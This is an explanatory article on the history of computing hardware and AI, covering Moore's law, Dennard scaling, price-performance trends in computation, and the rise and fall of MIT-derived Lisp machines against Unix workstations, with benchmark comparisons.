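# Computer hardware and AI progress, from Lisp machines to modern AI chips

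## Moore's law and the falling price of computation

Computer hardware is the processors, memory and wiring that run programs. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make machines do things that require intelligence in people, such as playing chess or answering questions in ordinary language. Since the 1960s, the amount of calculation a dollar buys has grown more than a hundred-million-fold, while AI programs have gone from solving small puzzles to writing software and proving theorems. Researchers disagree about how much of that progress came from cheaper and faster machines and how much from better methods. They have also disagreed about what kind of machine AI needs. Several laboratories built computers specially for AI in the 1970s and 1980s, most users then went back to ordinary ones, and specialised chips have returned since about 2015. Both disagreements concern compute, meaning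 the amount of calculation a program uses or the computing capacity available to it, and how quickly it became cheap.

### Transistors, processors and measures of speed

A transistor is an electrically controlled switch. The voltage on one terminal, the gate, controls whether current flows between two other terminals. A few transistors wired together can carry out a logical step, such as giving a 1 only if both inputs are 1, and a few hundred can add two numbers. An integrated circuit, or chip, holds many transistors on one piece of silicon. A processor is the chip (in older computers, the set of chips) that carries out a program's instructions, such as fetching a number from memory, adding it to another, or comparing the result with zero. Each of these basic steps is called an operation. A clock in the processor ticks at a fixed rate, and an instruction takes one or more ticks.

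The usual measure of computer speed before the 1990s was MIPS, millions of instructions per second. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) calculates it by dividing the clock rate by the number of ticks per instruction, then by a million. A processor that ticks 20 million times a second and needs four ticks for an average instruction runs at 5 MIPS. Comparisons in MIPS can mislead because processors have different instruction sets. Some offer 200 to 400 kinds of instruction and others only 30 to 50, so one machine may do in a single instruction what another does in several.

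FLOP/s measures only how many arithmetic operations a machine performs per second on floating-point numbers, which can have fractional parts. Neural networks and weather simulations consist almost entirely of such arithmetic. A program that searches through lists of words does hardly any, so it can run very well on a machine with a high MIPS figure and a poor FLOP/s figure. The FLOP/s figure that manufacturers quote is usually a theoretical peak calculated from the chip's specifications, and real programs seldom reach it.

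Price-performance is speed divided by price. A new chip that runs twice as fast as the old one but costs three times as much has worse price-performance. For a laboratory with a fixed budget and work that it can split among many machines, price-performance matters more than the speed of each chip. When each step has to wait for the one before, the speed of a single processor limits how quickly the work can finish.

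### What Moore predicted

Moore's law began as a point about manufacturing cost. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Gordon Moore (1965), then director of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, asked how many components a manufacturer should put on one chip. Adding components at first makes each one cheaper, because they share the cost of the silicon and the package. Beyond a certain number, the cost per component rises again because defects spoil more of the chips. Moore estimated that the cost per component in 1965 was lowest at 50 components. He observed that this number had roughly doubled every year and saw no reason for the doubling to stop for at least ten years, which would bring it to 65,000 by 1975. He based this projection on only five data points from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *"Moore's Law" Predicts the Future of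 Integrated Circuits*.

The forecast held up well enough that a decade later Moore could break the growth down into its causes. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, put the growth in complexity since 1959 at about 65,000-fold. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32, or 640 together, which left a factor of about 100. Moore credited the rest to "circuit and device cleverness", largely designs that wasted less of the chip's surface on isolation and wiring. Such cleverness had contributed more than either larger chips or finer lines, but he expected at most another factor of four from it, because once components cover almost the whole surface there is little waste left to remove. He therefore expected the pace to slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the 1970s. That is roughly the rate that larger chips and finer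 lines had produced on their own, since 640-fold growth in 16 years is a doubling every 1.7 years.

To turn a doubling time into yearly growth, raise 2 to the power 1/T, where T is the doubling time in years. Multiplying by 2^(1/T) once a year for T years gives exactly 2. Two conversions:

- T = 2 years: 2^(1/2) = 1.41, or growth of 41% a year.
- T = 1.5 years: 2^(1/1.5) = 1.59, or growth of 59% a year.

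The second conversion matters because people often quote Moore's law with a doubling time of 18 months. Nordhaus gives 18 months as Moore's own revised forecast, but Moore's 1975 paper gives two years. Over a decade, doubling every two years produces a 32-fold increase, while doubling every 18 months produces a 100-fold increase.

Moore's law describes growth in the number of components on a chip, not the speed or price of computers. In 1965 Moore also predicted that the cost of making one component would fall to a tenth by 1970, which differs from the price of a calculation. Nordhaus found that computing power grew 18% a year faster than Moore's law would imply between 1982 and 2001. But Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, tracked processors from the late 1990s onward on four standard tests and found slower growth than Moore's law throughout.

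### Why smaller transistors were also faster

Up to about 2005, what connected component counts to speed was Dennard scaling. Robert Dennard, Fritz Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out what happens when an engineer shrinks a transistor in every direction and lowers its voltage in proportion. Suppose that the length, the width, the thickness of the insulating layer under the gate and the voltage V all fall to 1/k of their old values. (The recipe also raises the concentration of impurities in the silicon by k, which keeps the transistor's internal boundaries in proportion.) Then:

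1. The electric field is voltage divided by distance. Both fall by the same factor, so the field stays the same and electrons move as fast as before.
2. The current per unit of width therefore stays the same too. The width is now 1/k of what it was, so the current I falls to 1/k.
3. Capacitance C is the charge that a part of the circuit takes up per volt. It is proportional to area divided by the thickness of the insulator, which gives (1/k²) ÷ (1/k) = 1/k.
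4. Delay is the charge to be moved, V × C, divided by the current I. That is (1/k × 1/k) ÷ (1/k) = 1/k, so the circuit switches k times as fast.
5. Power per transistor is V × I, or 1/k × 1/k = 1/k².
6. A transistor now takes up 1/k² of the old area and uses 1/k² of the old power. Power per unit of area does not change.

With k = 1.4, a shrink of about 30% in each dimension, twice as many transistors fit in the same space, each switches 1.4 times as fast, and the chip gives off no more heat than before. Moore had already written in 1965 that shrinking a circuit allows higher speed for the same power per unit area. Dennard and colleagues supplied the rules and tested them. They made transistors in two sizes, a factor of k = 5 apart, and the electrical curves of the small ones nearly matched those of the large ones after the large ones' voltages and currents were divided by five. The main discrepancy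 was that electrons moved about 10% less freely in the smaller devices.

The heat result is probably the most important of the six. Transistors give off heat, and a manufacturer who kept adding them without following Dennard's rules would eventually melt the chip. For that reason, The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) treats the scaling rules as necessary for Moore's law to last as long as it did. That seems right up to about 2005, but component counts kept rising after the rules failed.

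Dennard and colleagues also found that two properties do not improve as chips shrink. The first is the time signals take to cross a wire. Wires get thinner as well as shorter, so their resistance rises by a factor of k and the delay stays the same, even though the transistors are faster. The second is how sharply a transistor's current drops as the gate voltage falls, which depends on temperature. A transistor that is nominally off still leaks a little current, and lower operating voltages make it harder to switch off fully. Leakage became one reason the scaling broke down in the mid-2000s.

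### Processor speed up to 2003

Faster transistors were only part of the gain in processor speed. The standard textbook, Hennessy and Patterson's *Computer Architecture* (2012), compares the speed of single processors with that of the VAX-11/780, a minicomputer of the late 1970s. Speed grew by about 25% a year until the mid-1980s, mostly from better manufacturing. It then grew by about 52% a year for 17 years, which compounds to more than a thousandfold. After 2003, growth fell to at most 22% a year.

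Hennessy and Patterson attribute the faster period to design. Engineers learned to overlap instructions, first by starting one before the last had finished and later by running several at once. They also put small, fast memories called caches close to the processor so that it waited less for data. Hennessy and Patterson estimate that processors in 2003 ran 7.5 times as fast as they would have with better technology alone, assuming that technology would have increased speed by 35% a year. With the older rate of 25%, the factor is about 25, so the estimate of design's contribution depends heavily on the baseline but is large either way. Programmers also didn't have to rewrite existing programs to make them run faster on the next year's processor, and no later source of speed has been as convenient.

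### The price record

Comparing the price of a 1950s mainframe with that of a modern laptop requires a task that both can do. The Shape of Code's *How has the price of a computer changed over time?* (2025) describes one approach, which is to compare the price of a basic operation instead of the price of the whole machine. In the largest such comparison, Nordhaus collected price and performance figures for 253 devices, from mechanical calculators to the personal computers of 2006, and expressed their speed in multiples of the speed of a person calculating by hand. One unit is the speed of someone who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80 seconds.

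No single test works for all 253 machines, so Nordhaus linked several: the time to do an addition for the early machines, formulas combining arithmetic speed with memory and word length for the early electronic computers, and suites of real programs for recent ones. To calculate cost, he spread each machine's purchase price over its working life, assuming 2,000 hours of use a year, added running costs where he had data on them, and corrected for inflation.

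A chained index like this could drift badly over a century, so Nordhaus checked it against a direct test. A colleague ran 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions on an ordinary Dell computer. The Dell was 470 billion times as fast as a person by this test, and 410 billion times as fast by the chained index. The two results are close for a series that spans eleven orders of magnitude, although the test covers only arithmetic. Nordhaus also warns of large errors in the figures from before 1945.

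The price of computation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between the era of hand calculation and 2006, with nearly all of the decline coming after a break in the trend around 1944. Nordhaus states his rates in natural logarithms, so his "64 percent" a year after 1980 means multiplication by e^0.64, or 1.90, each year. His fitted rates in ordinary percentages are as follows.

| Period | Yearly growth in computing per dollar | Time to double |
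|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 57% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 53% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 44% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 24% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 110% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 84% | 1.1 years |

The price of computation fell more slowly from 1975 to 1985, the decade in which AI laboratories built their own computers, and then fell rapidly. Nordhaus could not determine exactly when the slowdown began or what caused it.

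*Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, compares four such series, including an earlier version of Nordhaus's work, *The Progress of Computing* (2001). AI Impacts concluded that computing per dollar had grown tenfold about every four years over the previous quarter of a century, or 78% a year. Growth was slower over the whole period since the 1940s, with MIPS per dollar rising tenfold every five years or a little more, and FLOP/s per dollar every 7.7 years.

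The four series' agreement on four years is weaker evidence than it looks. Two of them rest largely on the same data, which the roboticist Hans Moravec gathered. A third is a Wikipedia table that AI Impacts called dubious after failing to confirm its latest entry. Only two of the four include data after 2002.

AI Impacts gathered new figures for 2011 to 2017 and found a much slower rate, tenfold every 10 to 16 years, or 15% to 26% a year. It looked at graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once, because they offered the most computing per dollar. Peak speeds and launch prices gave the range of 10 to 16 years. A separate set of benchmark scores gave a doubling every 3.7 years, or tenfold in about 12. The rate was steady from 2011 to 2017, so any slowdown came before 2011.

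### Why the series disagree

Part of the gap between four years and 10 to 16 years may come from the measures. The older series consist mostly of general computers rated in MIPS or a similar measure, and the newer one of graphics chips rated in peak FLOP/s. Even for graphics chips, the rate varies with the data and the years. Coyle and Hampton, using figures from the research group Epoch AI, found a rate for 2006 to 2015 equivalent to tenfold every seven years. The size of any slowdown after the mid-2000s is therefore much less certain than its existence, which is still likely because Hennessy and Patterson's processor speeds, which don't depend on price data, slow down at about the same time.

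The choice of test can affect estimates of price-performance as much as the choice of machine. Based on Coyle and Hampton's figures for processors of 2000 to 2005, whole-number computing per dollar grew by 29% a year when measured by how soon one task finishes, and by 80% a year when measured by how many tasks finish in a given time. The number format also matters. AI Impacts found that the price-performance of graphics chips kept improving at ordinary precision between 2011 and 2017 but got worse at double precision, which uses twice as many digits. This was probably because makers had stopped devoting chip area to double precision, which few of their customers used.

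Nordhaus's price of computing fell more than twice as fast as the official US price index for computers. He argues that the official index tracks the prices of a computer's parts and features without measuring how fast it runs, and that computers now do much more than calculate. In late 2005, the processor accounted for $218 of the $809 price of a Dell desktop. The rest covered disks, ports, software and the case, whose prices fell more slowly. Nordhaus's measure is closer to what an AI laboratory pays for if it wants arithmetic and little else.

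### General-purpose and specialised hardware

Before graphics chips, this record consists almost entirely of general-purpose processors, which run any program reasonably well. The Intel processor in an office computer, for example, runs spreadsheets, web browsers and chess programs. Specialised hardware runs one kind of program much better than others. Google's Tensor Processing Unit, designed for the matrix arithmetic of machine learning, does that arithmetic very fast but could not replace the office computer's processor.

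Moore pointed out in 1965 that the engineering cost of a large circuit has to be spread over many identical copies. Specialised designs usually sell in smaller numbers, so their makers have fewer buyers to pay for the next version. Between the mid-1980s and 2003, these makers also competed with ordinary processors that became 52% faster every year.

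## Why AI laboratories built Lisp machines, 1974 to 1984

A Lisp machine is a single-user computer with a processor designed to run the programming language Lisp. In 1974 Richard Greenblatt, Thomas Knight and Jack Holloway began work on one at the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and most commercial Lisp machines descend from it. The laboratory's Lisp programs were outgrowing its large general-purpose computer, and no manufacturer offered a good replacement.

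### What Lisp demands of a computer

John McCarthy designed Lisp at MIT in the late 1950s for programs that work with symbols. Fortran, the main scientific language of the time, suits arithmetic on tables of numbers. AI researchers more often wanted to work with sentences, formulas, rules and plans, which vary in size and structure. Two large Lisp programs were Macsyma, which did algebra on formulas, and LUNAR, which used a database to answer questions asked in English. In Lisp the formula x + 3 is the list (+ x 3), which a program can search, rearrange or put inside a longer list. A Lisp program is itself a list, so one program can write or modify another.

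Knight (1979), in *Implementation of a List Processing Machine*, names two more features that set Lisp apart. Lisp allocates memory automatically, and it lets programmers run, debug and refine a program before they have fully specified it. The second feature suits research, where nobody knows at the start what the finished program will look like. But Lisp's conveniences make extra work for the computer, mainly in three areas.

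**Linked lists.** Lisp stores a list as a chain of nodes. Each node contains two pointers, which are memory addresses. The *car* points to an item, and the *cdr* points to the rest of the list. The list (3 2 1) takes three nodes, and the cdr of the last is the special value nil, which marks the end. An item can be another list, as in (3 (2 1)). A program can lengthen or shorten a list by changing one pointer, but the pointers take up a lot of memory, and the processor has to read each node before it can find the next.

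Lisp checks types while the program runs. A Fortran variable holds one type of value, such as whole numbers, so the compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions) can choose the right addition instruction in advance. A Lisp variable can hold a value of any type, so when a program reaches (+ a b), the computer has to find out whether a and b are small integers, floating-point numbers, integers too long for one unit of memory, or not numbers at all.

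**Garbage collection.** Lisp programs create nodes constantly, and the programmer does not say when to discard them. A routine called the garbage collector follows pointers from the program's variables to find every node the program can still reach, then frees the rest.

### The limits of the PDP-10

Most serious Lisp work in the early 1970s ran on the PDP-10, a large computer from the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) that many people used at once. Knight gave three reasons for replacing it: programs could address too little memory, users had too little computing power for the programming tools he wanted, and compiled Lisp code took up too much memory.

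The address problem came from a feature that had once made the PDP-10 a very good Lisp computer. The machine had 36-bit words and 18-bit addresses, so a node's two pointers filled one word exactly, and a single instruction could fetch either of them. But 18 bits can address only 2^18, or 262,144, words, which is about 1.2 million bytes. (Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues, in *Symbolics, Inc*, an MIT student paper, give the limit as 256 kilobytes, which confuses words with bytes.) Bawden, Greenblatt and colleagues (1977) reported in *LISP Machine Progress Report* that neither Macsyma nor LUNAR fitted entirely into this space, and they expected future programs that understood English to need five or ten times as much.

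Buying more memory would not have helped. David Moon, another member of the MIT group, later told Graylin and colleagues that the laboratory's shared computer had two megabytes of memory and cost something like a million dollars. If he remembered correctly, no single program could address all of that memory. DEC eventually added longer addresses to the PDP-10 line, but two of them no longer fitted into one word, so Lisp programmers would have had to redesign nearly all their internal data structures. *The Evolution of Lisp*, a history by Steele and Gabriel, who worked on several Lisp systems of the period, reports that only two versions of Lisp made the change.

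The shortage of computing power came from time-sharing, in which one computer switches rapidly among many users. This works well if most users are idle most of the time. Knight wanted an editor that tracked which functions called the one a programmer was changing, warned of likely problems and helped to fix them. Such an editor computes while its user thinks, so a shared computer could have supported only a few people using it. Large programs also competed for memory. The computer then spent much of its time moving them to and from the disk, and work on ambitious programs had to wait for quiet hours. Greenblatt promised in his original proposal, *The LISP Machine* (1974), that "the computer runs the same speed at 3pm as 3am".

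The PDP-10's instruction design made compiled Lisp code bulky. The Lisp compiler used only a small part of the machine's large instruction set, and it often needed several 36-bit instructions for a simple Lisp operation. Longer programs need more memory and more disk traffic, which made the other two problems worse.

Another option was DEC's VAX, a newer general-purpose computer with 32-bit addresses. Steele and Gabriel write that its instructions for calling functions did not suit Lisp, and that nobody fully solved the slow disk traffic that large Lisp programs caused on it. They saw no other suitable commercial machine coming at the end of the 1970s. The price of computation was falling unusually slowly, so waiting for ordinary computers to improve probably looked less attractive than it would have ten years later.

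### From MIT's prototype to four manufacturers

Peter Deutsch of Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center published the first concrete proposal for a Lisp machine in 1973. Greenblatt cited it the next year, when he set out to build a machine that would cost about $70,000 and run programs equivalent in size to several million PDP-10 words. The MIT group also borrowed from Xerox's Alto, an early personal computer with a large graphical screen. Unlike Xerox, MIT kept the noisy processors in a machine room and put only the screen, keyboard and mouse in the office. A user who logged in got a whole processor, with its own memory and disk, for the whole session.

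MIT's first prototype, CONS, was ready around 1975 but had no disk or terminal until 1977. Its successor, CADR, takes its name from the Lisp function that returns the second item of a list. It contained about 1,000 chips and had a clock cycle of about 180 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). Its 24-bit addresses reached 16.8 million words, 64 times as many as the PDP-10's. A typical CADR had only about half a megabyte of main memory. The rest of a program stayed on an 80-megabyte disk until the processor needed it, and the delay was tolerable because nobody else was using the disk. Four CADRs were running at MIT in December 1978, with six more under construction, and the laboratory eventually built dozens.

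Phillips (1999), in *If It Works, It's Not AI*, says that military funding for AI research declined in the late 1970s and that American researchers turned to industry to continue their work. The MIT group went into business around 1980, but its members disagreed about how to do it and split into two companies. Twenty-one people, most of them from the laboratory, founded Symbolics in 1980, and Greenblatt founded LISP Machine, Inc. (LMI). Symbolics had no computers at first, so its employees kept using the laboratory's, and in return the laboratory could use Symbolics software for free.

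Both companies began by selling copies of the CADR. Symbolics then designed the 3600, which made the company the leader in Lisp machine performance for the next five years, according to Steele and Gabriel. LMI's later machine, the Lambda, stayed closer to the MIT design. *Lisp Machines Come Out Of The Lab* (Creeger, 1983) calls it a direct descendant of CONS. Texas Instruments licensed the Lambda as the basis of its Explorer.

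Xerox's machines came from Deutsch's proposal and ran Interlisp, the main rival to MIT's dialect, MacLisp. The Alto was too small for Interlisp. The Dorado, finished in 1979, ran it faster than a late-model PDP-10 serving a single user, but Xerox never made it widely available. Xerox did sell the Dolphin, which was too slow to succeed, and, in the early 1980s, the faster Dandelion.

### Microcode and shorter programs

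Many processors of the 1970s carried out each instruction as a series of smaller steps, called microcode, which the manufacturer stored inside the processor. On the CADR, this store was writable and had room for about 16,000 steps. The MIT group could therefore design, test and change instructions for Lisp without rewiring anything. The group made single instructions for fetching a car or a cdr, for calling a function, and for several hundred less common operations such as searching a list.

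The CADR's circuits were fairly general. *CADR* (Knight, Moon and colleagues, 1979) describes a conscious effort to avoid very specialised features, so that the processor could interpret other instruction sets almost as well. Knight tested this by making it imitate the Nova, a small commercial computer. The CADR had a few circuits to speed up common Lisp steps, but most of what made it a Lisp machine was in the microcode. Symbolics built more support for Lisp into the circuits of its 3600, wherever that made the machine substantially faster.

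To show how much space the new instructions saved, Knight compiled a factorial function for both machines. (The factorial of 4 is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1.)

| | CADR | PDP-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 10 | 16 |
| Bits per instruction | 16 | 36 |
| Total bits | 160 | 576 |

The CADR version is 3.6 times as compact. More of the saving comes from shorter instructions (a factor of 2.25) than from fewer instructions (a factor of 1.6). The instructions can be short because they seldom contain a full address. Most take their operands from the top of the stack, the area of memory where a program keeps its intermediate results, or locate them by a short distance from a known starting point.

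The CADR's total is slightly understated because it leaves out a table attached to the function, from which the code takes a constant and a pointer. Adding two 32-bit words for them brings the total to 224 bits, still well under half the PDP-10's figure. However, the CADR code also checks that its argument is a number, which the PDP-10 code does not. One short function is weak evidence about large programs, but the result is in line with Greenblatt's 1974 target of a factor of nearly three.

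Bawden and colleagues also planned a compiler that would translate a user's functions directly into microcode. They expected this to make some functions up to 20 times as fast and others no faster. Such a compiler would have been hard to offer on a shared computer, because one user's faulty microcode could disrupt everyone else's work.

### Type tags and the addition of two numbers

A type tag is a group of bits stored with a value to indicate its type. Each 32-bit word on the CADR holds a 24-bit address or small integer, a five-bit tag and three other bits. The 3600 has 36-bit words. An ordinary integer or floating-point number takes 32 bits and its tag two, while an address takes 28 bits and its tag six. In both cases, the remaining two bits help store lists.

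On the PDP-10, two pointers filled a word and left no room for tags. MacLisp instead divided memory into pages, kept only one type of object on each, and worked out an object's type from its address. Bawden (2015) recalled in an online discussion that the scheme used the top nine of the 18 address bits. It took no space within the word, but Creeger points out that reserving areas for particular types fragments memory.

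The 3600 gained most from tags in arithmetic. Moon (1987), in *Symbolics Architecture*, describes how it carries out an Add instruction. All of the following happens at the same time:

- A fast memory inside the processor supplies the two operands.
- The integer unit adds them and checks that the sum fits into 32 bits.
- The floating-point unit, if the customer has bought one, starts adding them as floating-point numbers.
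- A separate circuit checks both tags.
- The processor decodes the next instruction.

If both tags mark integers and the sum fits, the instruction takes one clock cycle, and the type check adds no time. Otherwise the processor discards the integer sum and switches to a microcode routine, which waits for the floating-point result, converts the operands to a common type, or calls a Lisp function for rarer kinds of number.

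An ordinary processor has no circuit for tags, so the compiler has to spell out the check in instructions. The details depend on where the compiler puts the tag, but a simple version goes like this:

1. Isolate the tag of the first operand.
2. Compare it with the tag for integers, and jump to a general routine if it differs.
3. Do the same for the second operand.
4. Strip both tags, by shifting the bits or masking some of them out.
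5. Add the numbers.
6. Check whether the sum is too large, and jump to the general routine if it is.
7. Attach an integer tag to the result.

That comes to about ten instructions, one after another, for a single addition. Later compilers needed fewer, but in the early 1980s many programmers avoided the extra instructions by declaring in advance that both operands were integers, or by turning off the checks. If the programmers were wrong, the program could carry on with a false answer. *The Lisp Machine* (Withington, 1991) gives the example of adding 2,147,483,647 to itself. The answer is −2 in C, which does not check for overflow, and 4,294,967,294 in Lisp.

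Moon argued that complex programs never reach a point where it is safe to remove the checks. On the 3600, programmers could leave them in, because checking usually took no extra time. The CADR fell between the two designs. Its microcode checked tags in a separate step, using an instruction that picked out a few bits of a word and jumped to a different routine for each value.

Tags required extra storage. Moon calculated that the four bits the 3600 added to each 32-bit word increased the cost of main memory by 10% and of disk space by 11%.

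### Lists in half the space

Longer addresses could have made lists much bigger. A list node fit in one word on the PDP-10, but with two 24-bit pointers and their tags, it needed two on the CADR. To avoid this, the MIT group adopted an idea from Deutsch's proposal and put a two-bit code in every word. The code indicated whether the rest of the list began in the next word, was reached through a pointer in the next word, or was empty.

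Cdr-coding omits the cdr pointers when the items of a list sit next to each other in memory. This reduces the list (A B C D) from eight CADR words (256 bits) to four (128 bits). The PDP-10 needed 144 bits for the same list, so the CADR could store a simple list in slightly less space even though it could address 64 times as many words.

When a program attaches a new tail to such a list, there is no room for the extra pointer, so the machine creates a full two-word node elsewhere and leaves a forwarding pointer in the old place. This is an address with a special tag that automatically redirects any read of the old word to the new one. Greenblatt noted in 1974 that without forwarding pointers the system would have had to forbid attaching a new tail.

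### Function calls

Lisp programmers tend to split a program into many small functions, so a Lisp computer spends much of its time calling functions and returning from them. Each call puts the function's arguments, its local variables and the place to return to on top of the stack, and the return removes them. The CADR kept the top 1,024 words of the stack in a fast memory inside the processor. On the CONS prototype, reading this memory took 200 nanoseconds, compared with about a microsecond for main memory.

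Moon reported that the 3600 could call a function with one argument and return from it in fewer than 20 clock cycles, or under four microseconds on the model called the 3640. In that time it also checked the number of arguments and saved the information a programmer would need to trace an error. Moon argued that if calls are slow, programmers who care about speed will avoid them and produce code that is hard to maintain.

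### Garbage collection

A traditional garbage collector stops the program while it works. Bawden and colleagues warned that with an address space as large as the Lisp machine's, the pause could last several minutes. They chose a method by Henry Baker that spreads the work out. Whenever the program allocates memory, the collector copies a few of the objects still in use from an old region to a new one, and leaves forwarding pointers behind. Once it has copied everything the program can reach, it can reuse the entire old region.

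The program keeps running while some of its objects have moved and others have not, so each time it fetches a pointer, the system has to check whether that pointer leads into the old region. An ordinary processor would need extra instructions for each check. The CADR looked up the region automatically, using a special path into its address-translation circuits.

This hardware did little for users in the early years. Steele and Gabriel write that the MIT machines had no working garbage collector for quite some time, and that when one appeared, users preferred to switch it off. The address space was so large that a machine could run without garbage collection for days or even weeks before its user had to save everything to disk and start again. The standard tools were also written to create as little garbage as possible. Continuous garbage collection became generally accepted only after 1984,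 when Moon published a method that concentrates on recently created objects, most of which soon become garbage. Programmers later adapted this method to ordinary computers.

### How much faster the machines were

The first measurements, from August 1977, were mixed. Bawden and colleagues moved LUNAR and Macsyma to the CONS prototype and compared their speeds with those on the KA-10, an early PDP-10 model. LUNAR ran about three times as fast as it did in MacLisp on the KA-10. Macsyma ran at the same speed on both machines, although the group had not yet optimised all of it. Users would have noticed a larger improvement than these results show, because the PDP-10 times exclude delays caused by other users. The clearest gains in 1977 were still in space and availability. Both programs fitted into the new machine together with plenty of room left over, and one user had the whole machine.

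Moon later tried to isolate the effect of the 3600's design by comparing machines with the same clock cycle, about 200 nanoseconds. On a Fortran test, the VAX-11/780 was 1.8 times as fast as the Symbolics 3640. On a Lisp test called Boyer, the 3640 was 1.75 times as fast as the VAX running one Lisp system and 3.9 times as fast as the VAX running another. The 3640 checked every type during the Boyer test, while the VAX programs ran with their checks turned off.

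Moon worked for Symbolics, and he warned readers not to take the figures very seriously. They still suggest that the design made Lisp programs run faster, and that software mattered about as much, since switching the Lisp system on the VAX changed its speed by a factor of 2.2. Moon included one mass-produced microprocessor, Motorola's 68020, and found the 3640 to be 2.1 times as fast. But he had scaled the 68020's result down from 16 MHz to 10 MHz to match the clock cycles. At the chip's full speed, the 3640 was only about 1.3 times as fast.

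## How workstations displaced Lisp machines, 1984 to 1993

A workstation is a powerful single-user computer, usually running the Unix operating system. Several companies built workstations around the Motorola 68020, the mass-produced chip that came close to the Symbolics 3640 in Moon's comparison. In 1987 the fastest workstations overtook the Symbolics 3600 on standard Lisp tests, and by 1993 all four makers of Lisp machines had gone bankrupt or left the business.

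### Ordinary processors with enough memory

Motorola introduced the first chip in the family, the 68000, in 1979. Its 24-bit addresses could reach 16.8 million bytes, about 14 times as much as a program could use on the PDP-10. The 68020 followed in 1984, with 32-bit addresses that could reach four billion bytes. Sun Microsystems and Apollo Computer combined these chips with a large screen, a mouse and a network connection. Their workstations removed two of Knight's three reasons for building a Lisp machine: the small address space and the shared processor. The third, bulky compiled code, mattered less as memory became cheaper.

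Sun's first 68020 workstations, the Sun-3 series, appeared in September 1985. *Another interesting bunch of stuff* (BostonU SysMgr, 1985), a mailing-list post by a system manager at Boston University, passed on figures from Sun. They rated the new machine at 2.0 MIPS on integer calculations, compared with 1.09 for the VAX-11/780. The post put its price at about $35,000. (Phillips calls Symbolics's rival the "Sun 6800", but Sun's models had names such as 3/260 and 4/260. The name probably comes from a confusion with Motorola's 68000.)

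### Gabriel's benchmarks

*Performance and Evaluation of Lisp Systems* (Gabriel, 1985) reports a four-year study at Stanford University. Richard Gabriel sent the same small programs to the developers of many Lisp systems and collected their times. Four of the tests:

- TAK is a function that calls itself until it has made 63,609 calls and 47,706 subtractions. It tests function calls and little else.
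- Boyer simplifies logical formulas by applying rewriting rules, then checks whether the result is always true.
- Browse matches patterns against a small database. Gabriel designed it to resemble an expert system, a program that answers specialist questions by applying a large set of rules.
- Destructive repeatedly cuts lists in half and splices the pieces together.

The table gives times in seconds. The 1987 figures come from *Gabriel Benchmarks*, a confidential comparison by GigaMos Systems, which bought what was left of LMI. The Symbolics machine has an optional unit that fetches instructions in advance.

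| Test | Symbolics 3600 (1985) | Sun (1985) | Sun 3/260 (1987) | Sun 4/260 (1987) | TI Explorer II (1987) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAK | 0.43 | 1.44 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Boyer | 9.40 | 31.26 | 6.58 | 3.40 | 6.03 |
| Browse | 21.43 | 61.94 | 22.1 | 5.09 | 12.60 |
| Destructive | 2.18 | 7.46 | 1.20 | 0.52 | 0.94 |

The Sun that Gabriel tested took about three times as long as the 3600. Two years later the Sun 3/260, with a 68020, beat the 3600 on three of the four tests. The Sun 4/260, which used Sun's own new processor, was 2.8 to 5.4 times as fast as the 3600.

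Comparing the newest Suns with the 3600 is a little unfair, because Symbolics designed the 3600 in the early 1980s. The Explorer II, a Lisp machine with a custom Lisp chip, roughly matched the 3/260 on TAK and beat it on the other three tests. The 4/260 was still 1.8 to 3.2 times as fast as the Explorer II.

A larger problem is that the Sun programs declared the types of all their variables, so the compiler could leave out many checks that the Lisp machines still made. GigaMos Systems expected that without these declarations the Suns would take several times as long as the Explorer II, but it gave no measurements and was itself developing a Lisp machine. On a floating-point test, however, the 3/260 did take 69 seconds and the 3600 less than four, so some programs clearly ran badly on a Sun. Sims (1988), in *Re: Gabriel benchmark results*, warned that such benchmarks give only a ballpark figure.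 A factor of 1.2 in the table means little, but a factor of four or five is probably meaningful.

The comparison also includes GigaMos's own unfinished processor, the K. In December 1987 it ran Boyer in 1.8 seconds and TAK in 0.03, roughly twice as fast as the Sun 4/260. It was slower than the Sun on several other tests, including Puzzle, which took the K 7.9 seconds and the Sun 1.7. A new Lisp processor could still beat Sun's best on some programs, but no longer in general. GigaMos soon collapsed because of an unrelated lawsuit.

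### Common Lisp and better compilers

Until the mid-1980s, a program written in one laboratory's dialect of Lisp often needed heavy changes to run in another's. Common Lisp, which Guy Steele described in a 1984 book, gave manufacturers a shared standard and made it easier for customers to move their programs to other machines. Daniel Weinreb lists himself and David Moon, both founders of Symbolics, among the language's five main designers (Weinreb, in *Rebuttal to Stallman’s Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI*).

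Symbolics also lost an early chance to sell Lisp for those machines. According to Phillips, it had a group of programmers working on a Lisp for ordinary computers in 1983 and laid them off to save money. They helped found Lucid, where Gabriel joined them, so he had a commercial interest in what he was measuring. Sun, Hewlett-Packard, IBM and Silicon Graphics agreed to sell Lucid's Lisp with their computers. Franz Inc., another supplier, started in Berkeley in 1984 and took its name from Franz Lisp, a dialect developed at the university there. That same year, Gold Hill Computers released a $495 Common Lisp for the IBM PC, which had sold more than 6,000 copies by 1986.

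Compilers for ordinary computers could still be improved a lot. Over his four years of testing, Gabriel saw some Lisp systems become two or three times as fast overall, and up to four times as fast on single tests. He thought this was partly because of the published comparisons, since developers who saw a poor result usually improved their systems.

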